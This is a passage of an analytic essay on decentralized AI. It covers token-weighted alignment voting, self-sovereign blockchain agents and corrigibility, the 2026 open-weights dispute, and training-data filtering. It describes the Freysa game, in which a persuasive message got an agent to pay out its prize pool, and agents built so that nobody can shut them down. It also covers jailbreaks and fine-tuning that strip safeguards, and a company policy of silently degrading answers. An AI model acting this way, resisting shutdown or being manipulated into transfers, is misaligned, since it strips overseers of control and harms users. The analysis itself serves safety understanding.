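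It is less clear that a community chose these opinions. Sentient says in a press release carried by DL News that more than 650,000 people took part in a campaign to claim ownership tokens for Dobby. To get one, they had to pass a randomized IQ test meant to show that they were human and intelligent, which seems at odds with the community's aim that AI belong to everyone. Claiming a token is different from choosing a model's values. Oh and colleagues describe the data behind Dobby as coming from a small campaign that did not use smart contracts. Ownership is also limited because Dobby is derived from Llama, and everyone who uses it must accept Meta's licence.

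### Constitutions and public input

The labs also write down the values they want. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, the model critiques its own answers against the list, and the developers train it on the results. Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses for Claude, and OpenAI has a similar document called a model specification. Outsiders can therefore read what a lab says it wants and complain when a model behaves differently, but they have no vote on the text.

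The labs have experimented with giving the public a say in how models behave. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, in which Anthropic took part, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them. According to Allen and colleagues, a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard ones. OpenAI funded several experiments in collective decisions about model behaviour, and researchers at Google DeepMind used language models to draft statements that people with different views could accept. These projects ran into familiar political problems. Public opinion shifted, the participants were not always representative, and views on polarizing subjects were hard to combine.

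In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) criticize how little power the participants had. Anthropic's own constitution and the public's overlapped little, yet by their account Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models. They call such exercises consultation, because people give their opinions but the company makes the decisions.

They argue more broadly that models often do harm because of whom they are aligned with, even when the alignment works. Companies tend to train models on the preferences of a narrow, mostly Western group, which also makes the models' answers less varied. Peter and Devlin want developers to consider the setting in which a model will be used, make room for conflicting values, and give the people affected real influence. Their examples are a chatbot that advises voters and a character in a video game. A game villain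 can say things that would be unacceptable from a voting adviser, so the same rules would not suit both.

Peter and Devlin think that disagreement within a community is valuable and that alignment should preserve it. This ideal differs from both the labs' and Sentient's. Sentient looks for a community's consensus and trains the model to defend it. A crypto community surely includes people who think some coins are scams, but Dobby's training gives their views little weight.

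Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, try to combine safety with more choice for users. They think alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness, and has neglected what helps people live well. Because people disagree about the good life, they want users and communities to choose the goals, and many legitimate bodies to oversee AI instead of one. For example, a user could ask a model to discourage late-night shopping. The user would have agreed to this guidance, whereas a company that secretly did the same to everybody would be imposing its own idea of a good life. They accept that some people will only want a model that follows instructions, but they require every system to remain safe, so somebody still has to decide which instructions are unsafe.

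Allen and colleagues conclude that people have explored community governance of alignment but have not put it into practice. They think it suits some decisions better than others. A public vote could reasonably choose the principles for the later stages of training, but it could not review the enormous amount of text a base model learns from, and it would be little help in choosing the number of layers in a network. The main obstacle may be that companies have no strong reason to give up control. Blockchain projects have more practice at sharing control, but in the networks for checking AI computations that Allen and colleagues discuss, governance covers technical settings and not the models' values.

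A vote also needs to bind the developer, but a smart contract cannot retrain a model on computers elsewhere. In principle, developers could lose their stake unless they proved they had trained the model as the community decided. The methods for proving this are still far from working on the largest models.

### One holder against a hundred

Oh and colleagues plan to weight each member's opinions by stake. Suppose a community votes on whether its model may criticize crypto. One person holds 600 tokens and wants to forbid it, while a hundred others hold 4 tokens each and want to allow it. With one vote per token, the large holder wins by 600 votes to 400.

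Some DAOs try to correct this by giving each wallet votes equal to the square root of its tokens. The large holder then has √600, or about 24.5 votes. Each of the others has √4 = 2, or 200 together, so they win. But the large holder can put 6 tokens in each of 100 wallets. Each wallet then gets √6 ≈ 2.45 votes, for a total of 245, which is more than the others' 200.

| Voting rule | Large holder | The other 100 people | Large holder's share |
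|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Square root, one wallet each | 24.5 | 200 | 11% |
| Square root, large holder uses 100 wallets | 245 | 200 | 55% |
| One vote per person | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Someone who divides T tokens equally among k wallets gets √(k × T) votes, so the large holder needs only 67 wallets to win. The others could split their tokens too. If everybody put one token in each wallet, the result would again be 600 to 400, the same as without the square root.

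Square-root voting therefore works only if the network can tell when a hundred wallets belong to one person. Sentient's entrance test was one attempt to keep out fake participants. Another is World, a blockchain identity system that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Allen and colleagues note that identity checks conflict with the privacy that blockchain communities value and that existing solutions are imperfect. The zero-knowledge proofs Buterin favours might reduce this conflict, but somebody would still have to check once that each person is real.

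Even a perfect vote count would establish only what the members want, not who should be a member. A model used by millions of people affects many who own no tokens, and a hundred honest voters could choose values that harm those people.

### Harmful users and harmful makers

One safety objection to Hermes, consistent with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's warning about misuse, is that a model that follows its user's instructions will also follow a harmful user's. Nous's proposal to put guardrails in the application can work when a company runs the model for its customers, because the company can filter requests and watch for abuse. It fails when a harmful user downloads the weights and builds their own application.

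Defenders of user loyalty can reply that a model loyal to its maker has the same fault on a larger scale. A lab's model may refuse to help a criminal, but the lab can retrain it for whatever purpose its leaders choose. Those leaders also have far more computing power than any ordinary user, as well as stronger, unreleased models. More than a billion people use AI systems each month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues. A company could therefore shift public opinion by slightly slanting its model's answers, and each user would see only a few of them.

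The reply is right that obedience to a company doesn't guarantee safety, but harmful users are still just as dangerous. Governments can at least try to inspect the small number of labs, whereas there are many users, and only one would have to succeed if a model could guide someone through making a plague. A community's model has both problems, because its members may want something harmful, or one large holder may control the vote and use the model as a private owner would.

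A developer can also train a model to refuse certain things no matter who asks. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic. Nous makes a much smaller exception with its three categories. Such a rule would protect people from both users and developers as long as it stayed in the model. But Anthropic can rewrite its constitution and retrain Claude, and anyone with Hermes's weights can train away its few refusals.

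## AI agents on blockchains that no one can shut down

Some crypto developers want to build AI agents that nobody, including their makers, can change or switch off once they are running. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give that name to AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. They consider such agents a near-term possibility.

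Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) distinguish sovereignty from autonomy in *Trustless Autonomy*. An autonomous agent acts without constant supervision, but somebody may still be able to take control of it, whereas nobody can override a sovereign agent.

### Why developers want agents without owners

The main attraction is that users would not have to trust an owner. If people deposit their savings with an agent that trades for them, a developer who holds the key to the account can steal the money. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people trust these agents because the agent holds the key, so no human can suddenly sell everything.

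Developers also want services that nobody can censor. The company that hosts an ordinary agent can close its account, the company that supplies its language model can cut it off, and a government can order either company to do so. An agent-run fund that pays grants to dissidents, for example, might not last long.

Blockchains suit this purpose because, as Allen and colleagues note, people can open accounts and send money without registration or identification. Software can do the same. Payments are also irreversible, which protects the recipient but hurts anyone who sends money by mistake.

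Some people in crypto worry about combining AI agents with blockchains. Qiao Wang, an investor interviewed in Blockworks' *AI needs to be decentralized*, doesn't want one central entity to control powerful models, but he finds it "a little bit scary" that agents could use an unstoppable form of money without anyone's permission.

### A wallet, a contract and a sealed processor

The agent's wallet is a secret key that authorizes payments from a blockchain account, so whoever knows the key controls the money. A smart contract can add rules, such as who may receive payments, and anyone can check that the agent followed them. Language models are far too large to run on a blockchain, so the agent's model runs on an ordinary computer, whose owner might steal the key or rewrite the agent's instructions.

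Sealed hardware is meant to prevent this. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, so even the machine's owner cannot read or alter them. It can also produce a proof that it is running the program the developer published. Users still have to trust the code and the company that made the chip. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that "trustless" systems often only move trust from one place to another.

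The machine's owner can still switch it off. An agent could get around this by renting computers from a network of strangers who accept tokens as payment. If one host shut it down, the agent could restart on another, provided a copy of its memory survived. Hu and colleagues conclude that such an agent could run for as long as it could pay its hosts.

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an experiment in which developers gave an AI full control of a social media account and had it post every 30 minutes. A developer could normally control an agent's memory, the program that runs it, its accounts or the underlying model. The developers write that the result is a "puppet show" unless each of these is credibly independent. Few agents would pass this test. A manager at a crypto finance company told Hu and colleagues that the models, and the logic connecting them, are not on the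 blockchain, and that people interact with the agents on centralized platforms.

### Freysa's 482 messages

Freysa was a public game in which an AI agent guarded a pool of money. According to Bitcoinist, the game began on 22 November 2024, and the agent's one instruction was not to transfer the money under any circumstances. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message and try to persuade it to break this rule. The pool received 70% of each fee, and the price of a message rose to nearly $450 during the game. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, points out that anyone could inspect the agent's code and instructions.

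Freysa received 482 messages from 195 people. The last message got Freysa to transfer the whole pool, as The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported. The winner received $47,316.05, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*.

The agent itself authorized the payment, so the winner did not need to steal a key or break any cryptography. Sealed hardware would have allowed the payment, because blockchains and sealed processors protect an agent's decisions from interference but don't improve them.

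Freysa resisted 99.8% of the messages, which is a poor record for an agent that any number of strangers can approach. If each message has an independent 0.2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 messages works is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The message fee gave Freysa some protection. Each message cost $450 and the prize was $47,000, so an attempt was worth paying for only if it had at least about a 1% chance of success. An agent that reads social media lacks this protection because strangers can send it messages for free.

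The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the payout as harm to property. That label is odd for a game whose players had paid for the chance to win the money, but it would fit a similar payout by an agent managing other people's savings.

### How much Truth Terminal decided

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey, posts absurd and often crude messages on X and became famous as the first AI to make a fortune. In 2024 Marc Andreessen sent it a one-time grant of $50,000 in Bitcoin, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI agent funded by Marc Andreessen adopts its own memecoin*. Fans then launched a token called GOAT, and the bot endorsed it. About a week later, Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put GOAT's total value at almost $300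 million and the bot's own holdings at more than $500,000. GOAT's total value later peaked at about $1 billion.

News reports contradict Hu and colleagues' description of Truth Terminal as a chatbot that independently managed its social media account and wallet. Ayrey said he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that he also approved the bot's posts before they appeared.

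Ayrey said that the bot wrote all its own posts and that he did not put messages into its prompts. He could still have shaped its output, as an editor can shape a publication without writing it. Blockworks' writer guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, but gave no proof. Hundreds of people had also spent months promoting their own tokens to the bot, so its focus on crypto was hardly spontaneous.

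The AI supplied the words, Ayrey controlled publication and the money, other people created the token, and traders set its price. By the standard of the pet rock experiment, Truth Terminal was much closer to a puppet than to a sovereign agent. But it shows that an AI can influence where a lot of money goes without owning any, if enough people follow what it writes.

### Who answers for an agent

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people experienced in deploying decentralized agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels, mostly from a 2025 Ethereum conference. They recruited many interviewees through other interviewees, so the study describes the views of a small circle of builders, not of the people who use the agents or lose money to them.

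Several interviewees said that an agent could not be held responsible. One, a game developer, argued that a probabilistic model has no intentions, so nobody can meaningfully punish or reward it. Another said that agents have no body with which to feel pain. Responsibility could then fall on the original developer, the owners of the computers running the agent, the holders of its token, or nobody. Hu and colleagues consider the question largely unresolved.

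One developer thought their team remained legally responsible for whatever its agent did because the team controlled whether the agent kept running, even though somebody else had launched the associated coin. Tying responsibility to control is sensible, but a team could then escape responsibility by giving up its ability to stop the agent. Buterin's "tax on control", under which companies that give up control of a model owe less when it does harm, could reward the same step. A law could avoid this by holding people liable for launching an agent that they knew nobody could stop.

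The builders had not foreseen many of these problems. The creator of a social app said that agents there break the community's norms with posts that nobody can delete. Another developer compared a fully independent agent to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database".

### Why safety researchers want an off switch

Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. Mainstream researchers want every capable agent to be corrigible because developers may not discover until an agent is in use that training gave it the wrong goal. Developers then need to be able to fix the agent, but MIRI warns that it may have reason to resist.

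Developers can't reliably tell whether an agent they have built has good or bad goals, so it makes sense to require every agent to accept shutdown. An agent with good goals usually loses little by accepting, while one with bad goals could do enormous damage by refusing. This argument assumes that whoever can shut the agent down is reasonably trustworthy, an assumption many crypto developers reject.

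Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which Microsoft released for public consultation on 14 September 2026, is a current statement of the mainstream view. Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. These rules support each other because people who can't see what a model is doing won't know when to stop it. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must also fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

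Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), so the draft does not yet show how well a model will obey it. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) notes that the code covers only Microsoft's in-house models. The code therefore places no duty on a developer who seals someone else's open-weight model inside a processor.

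Corrigibility in practice requires both a model that will stop when ordered to and a person who can give the order. A sealed agent could contain a model that would comply and still be unstoppable, because nobody has the authority to command it. If the agent obeyed everyone who told it to stop, any stranger could shut it down with a message. Someone therefore has to hold a special key, but the builders set out to create an agent without a keyholder.

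An agent without an owner is not necessarily dangerous. It might pay its own bills by providing services to people, as Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out in distinguishing "self-sovereign" agents from "rogue" ones. But nobody could intervene if a useful agent later became harmful. In *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, a LessWrong user is alarmed that people are building such agents and reports finding no discussion of them on the forum.

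### Tampering and repair

If the agent that runs the fund for dissidents is sealed, a corrupt founder cannot empty the account and a hostile government cannot redirect the payments. But if the government's supporters feed the agent false information until it starts paying them, the founder can't correct it, because the hardware blocks all changes to the program and can't distinguish a repair from an attack.

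In an experiment called Spore.fun, sealed agents issued their own tokens and could produce new agents. A developer told Hu and colleagues that people had attacked one agent by flooding its social media feed with messages about a token until the agent believed it owned the token.

The case for making software unstoppable is stronger when the software is simple. At the Ethereum conference, Tomasz Stanczak, who founded the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, contrasted ordinary contract code, which is strict and makes almost no mistakes, with language models, which hallucinate and make surprising decisions. People who have studied a short contract before trusting it with money have good reason to want nobody to alter it. They can't check a language model's future decisions in the same way. Developers still use language models because some jobs, such as judging grant applications, are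 too complicated for fixed rules.

An off switch would still work on most of today's agents, which are much weaker than a superintelligence. Goertzel doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence for long, so he might expect any off switch to fail eventually.

### Partial control and its costs

Many proposals would give people some power over an agent without giving any one person complete control. The simplest is a spending limit. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) distinguishes agents that only advise, agents that transact within fixed permissions, and agents that manage their own funds without human approval. For the second kind, a contract could block any payment above a certain amount. With a limit of $1,000 a day, Freysa's winner would have needed about seven weeks to collect the whole prize. But the agent could not have made a large payment in an emergency, and the limit would only have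 slowed the loss unless somebody could stop it.

A time lock makes the contract wait, perhaps for two days, between announcing a payment and making it. This gives people time to spot a mistake, although again somebody must be able to cancel the payment. The delay would cost a trading agent money, because rivals could see its plans and act first. Developers can also put a time lock on changes to the agent itself. Users who dislike a change can then withdraw their money before it takes effect, but urgent repairs would also have to wait.

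An emergency council would give the power to intervene to a group. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees suggested a group of key holders who could jointly approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it, and another wanted human "counselors" to veto risky actions. The number of keys required involves a trade-off. For a council of nine:

| Keys needed to freeze the agent | Members who could freeze it wrongly | Members who could block a necessary freeze |
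|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |

A low threshold makes it easier to stop a dangerous agent, but also easier for a government to censor a harmless one by pressuring a few members. If the council can freeze the money but not spend it, corrupt members can interrupt the service but can't steal the money. Developers could let token holders decide instead, but then a few large holders might control the outcome.

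*TRUST* (2026) proposes that agents get approval from a network of auditors before sensitive operations, such as deleting files or transferring money, but do routine work without it. This would catch some mistakes before they became irreversible. But users would have to trust the auditors, and somebody would have to decide in advance which operations were sensitive. A harmful social media post, for example, might count as routine.

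Spore.fun's developers tried shutting agents down automatically. If the market value of an agent's token fell for two weeks, the server stopped running the agent. No human had to make the decision, but the rule removed agents for being unpopular, regardless of whether they were dangerous, so an agent that made money by deceiving people would have kept running.

Ayrey considered a more traditional solution for Truth Terminal, in which a charitable trust would hold its assets and a board of trustees would guide its development. This would make particular people responsible for the bot but give up the idea that an agent should have no human guardians.

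Hu and colleagues found that a shutdown mechanism is difficult to add to sealed hardware later, and that having one defeats the purpose of removing human control. A developer who wants an unstoppable agent can leave out all these protections. One interviewee said that most agents would still collapse if somebody cut off their data or their access to a company's model. That dependence will shrink as developers move to open-weight models on rented computers. Another interviewee warned that even after a successful shutdown, it is very hard to prove that an agent won't start up again somewhere else.

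## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

People who run open-weight models on their own computers do not need a company's permission to keep using them, and agents built on those models do not need it to keep running. In the summer of 2026, politicians and companies in Washington argued over whether this independence was a safeguard or a threat. The dispute began when users suddenly lost access to two closed models.

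### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

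According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same tasks to weaker models and that several found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

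The episode gave advocates of decentralized AI a very strong example. One letter had cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it would not have affected anyone running an open-weight model at home. The order also cut off partners who were using Mythos to protect software, and some American organizations had to wait two weeks for permission to use it again.

Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Many builders of decentralized AI would prefer that nobody had that power. Both sides can cite the test with Kimi. If other models could find the same flaws, suspending Fable did little to hinder attackers. But if the ability had been dangerous, Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable, whereas nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

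### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The company claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then only five weeks old, and substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026).

American officials reacted within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, or training its own model on Fable's best answers. The Decoder reports that he also accused the company of having access to Nvidia chips under American export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models.

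*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes two camps in Washington. One would restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure, and the other consists largely of engineers who rely on them. Fedasiuk would punish labs that use large-scale fraud to access a rival's model but would leave distillation legal. He argues that every AI lab uses distillation and that anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. He expects that ending the fraud would slow Chinese labs but not stop them, because they also do their own serious research.

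### What the open letter asks for

The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories within days, by ComplexDiscovery's count, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the number at 235 by 2 August. The signatories include the chip and cloud companies Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft, the investors Andreessen Horowitz, and open-source organizations such as Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google joined late. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

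The signatories want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying separately. They argue that open weights prevent a few companies from controlling a technology everyone needs. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

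The letter does not mention China, although a Chinese model prompted it. It discusses cyberattacks but not biological weapons or models that pursue their own goals. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but do not explain what evidence would be enough to justify protections before a disaster. Waiting for demonstrated harm may be reasonable when the harm would be minor, but not when it could be an engineered pandemic.

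None of the signatories promises to publish its own best model, so OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing. Chip and cloud companies could even profit, since people need hardware to run the models they download. Thompson (2026) explains in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that open weights save a company the cost of developing a model, but the company still has to pay to run it. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's Sol. But K3 reportedly used many more tokens per answer, which could cancel the saving.

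### Anthropic's position

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Such a government might give its best model only to its army and secret police, so rules about open weights would make no difference. He also fears misuse and misalignment, and thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones on both counts because developers can't easily monitor or restrict them. But he points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop a terrorist from downloading one.

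Amodei asks for three other measures. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese labs get within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips. Finally, he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it also has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons.

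Both Amodei and the signatories oppose a blanket ban on open-weight models and want specific laws against unlawful copying. But the signatories would let developers publish unless someone shows real harm, while Amodei would require developers to pass a test first.

His statement does not specify the level of ability at which testing would begin or what would happen to an open model that failed. If the developer could not publish a model that failed, the test would in effect ban that model, though not open weights in general. Equal rules might also be harder on open developers. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can add filters and monitor its users, but an open developer has to make the weights themselves safe enough to release to people who may alter them.

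The statement also does not discuss the danger of American companies becoming too powerful, although Amodei has written about it elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses him of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt startups' and universities' less capable models, which answers part of the charge. A small developer whose model did reach the threshold would still find the tests a heavier burden than Anthropic would.

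A day after Amodei's statement, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei signed it, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose company had signed the letter on open weights. A government could support both requests, but the pacing would have to apply to open-weight developers too, or they would catch up while the others slowed down.

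### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, opposes concentrated control but does not defend "openness at all costs". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. But he thinks safety-minded people have too easily concluded from that danger that a few companies should decide who may work with the best models.

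Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently make its product's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski writes that "good intentions are not a governance system," and his deeper complaint is that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

He proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public bodies would share large amounts of computing power and access to leading models. Scientists could then do frontier work without joining a secretive lab. He compares this to the early internet, whose designers chose open protocols that anyone could build on. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect because, unlike a protocol for sending data, a leading AI model might help someone design a virus.

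A commons could let outside scientists study a dangerous model without publishing its weights, which might satisfy people on both sides of the dispute. Somebody would still have to choose the scientists, though many institutions could share that decision. Money is a harder problem because, as Konwinski admits, the commons could not match the biggest labs' budgets. He hopes that scarcity would push its members towards designs and alignment methods that the labs overlook. The members would probably also need to borrow the labs' best models, so they would not be fully independent.

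### Weights that nobody can recall

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, after it has learned the dangerous facts. Someone who has the weights can continue the training with examples of the model complying. This fine-tuning can quickly bring back the hidden knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning consistently undoes existing safeguards within a few hundred steps. A closed developer can respond to a new attack by adding a filter for every user at once, as Anthropic did in June. When the weights are public, attackers will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

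The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of this risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. Developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users.

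Defenders of open weights reply that outsiders can find faults in a model they can inspect. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments depended on full access to models' weights, so openness does help safety research, though finding a fault in a model does not fix it in every copy.

The open letter also argues that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. This is convincing for software, where the Firefox developers could use the same model as attackers to find flaws and release fixes sooner. Amodei doubts that the argument holds for biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a vaccine campaign takes years even in the best case. Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers therefore depends on how fast each can act, so the answer may differ between software and biology.

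Closed models also have security failures. Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards within days of its release, and OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face the same month the letter appeared. A thief who stole a closed model's weights could misuse them in the same ways as open weights, while the public would get none of the benefits of open release. These problems are good reasons not to trust a company merely because its model is closed, but they don't make published weights safer. A company can at least repair a closed model if its weights haven't been stolen.

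### Open source without tokens

Many of the people defending open weights have nothing to do with crypto. A week after the order against Anthropic, Lambert and Xu (2026) published *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an essay for general readers that several media outlets had turned down. Nathan Lambert writes Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes models for other scientists to study, signed the letter and helped produce *Deep Ignorance*. People like these want to inspect and adapt models and avoid depending on one supplier, and they have no token that would rise in price if they won.

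Some companies with crypto ties also signed, including the exchange Coinbase, the AI service Venice, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Bittensor, SingularityNET and Sentient are not on the August list of signatories. The letter does not mention blockchains.

Token projects can use the dispute to promote their networks, but the argument for open weights doesn't support buying a token, since anyone could download Kimi K3 without one. Grayscale's *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving*, written before the dispute, asserts that the growth of AI increases the need for decentralized alternatives. Grayscale had a financial interest in this argument because it had filed papers for a fund that would let investors profit from Bittensor's token.

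The dispute does strengthen the case for one service that token networks offer, which is running models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own that much hardware, so most have to use K3 through a company that runs it, and a government can send that company a letter too. A network of many independent hosts would be harder to shut down.

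K3 is also less free than its label suggests. According to TechInformed, its licence requires larger businesses that offer the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, though internal use is exempt. Moonshot alone trained K3 and will decide whether to release the next version. By contrast, people trained Covenant-72B together over Bittensor, but it was only roughly as good as a model from 2023. For now, people who want a strong model outside the American labs' control mostly rely on a few centralized companies that choose to release theirs.

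### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer could instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tested this approach with biology. Prime Intellect helped with hardware problems during training, so the work had support from both communities.

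The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program first searched the training documents for terms connected with biological threats and passed the more than 90% that contained fewer than two such terms. A small AI model could then classify the remaining documents, to keep harmless biology that happened to use suspicious terms. The process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had caught, about 8% of the main training text.

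The researchers tested the filtered models on harmless facts related to biological weapons. The standard test was easy to cheat, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tried a version that did not show the model the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of other subjects and common sense, they did about as well as unfiltered models.

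The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning their models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models still showed much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly broke those added safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

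This is the best evidence that an open-weight model can have a lasting safeguard, but an attacker could still get around it. The fine-tuning attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined group could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think such a group would struggle more to find good training material, since the harmless substitute they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to assemble. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search engine. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but none that they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

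The models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots, and multiple-choice questions are a weak test of whether someone could make a weapon. Filtering seems to work well for precise facts that appear in few documents. It works less well against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, so it would not fix a model with bad goals.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar on one of the most capable open models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from training before it published the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%. The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement, and the public still got a model far better at hacking than the one it had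 in July.

One reason may be that Moonshot started filtering late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base had already been trained on whatever K3's data contained about hacking, and Moonshot could only leave such material out of the later training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text from the beginning.

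Hacking ability may also be harder to remove than knowledge of viruses. A model that is very good at writing and repairing programs can work out how to break them, as the Amazon report on Fable suggests. Removing that ability might require making the model worse at the programming people want it for. Maier still praises Moonshot for describing frankly how it measured and reduced the danger, which is unusual in an announcement of a new model. But Moonshot measured what the model could do at release, and someone with the weights could train it further.

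### How far open models lag

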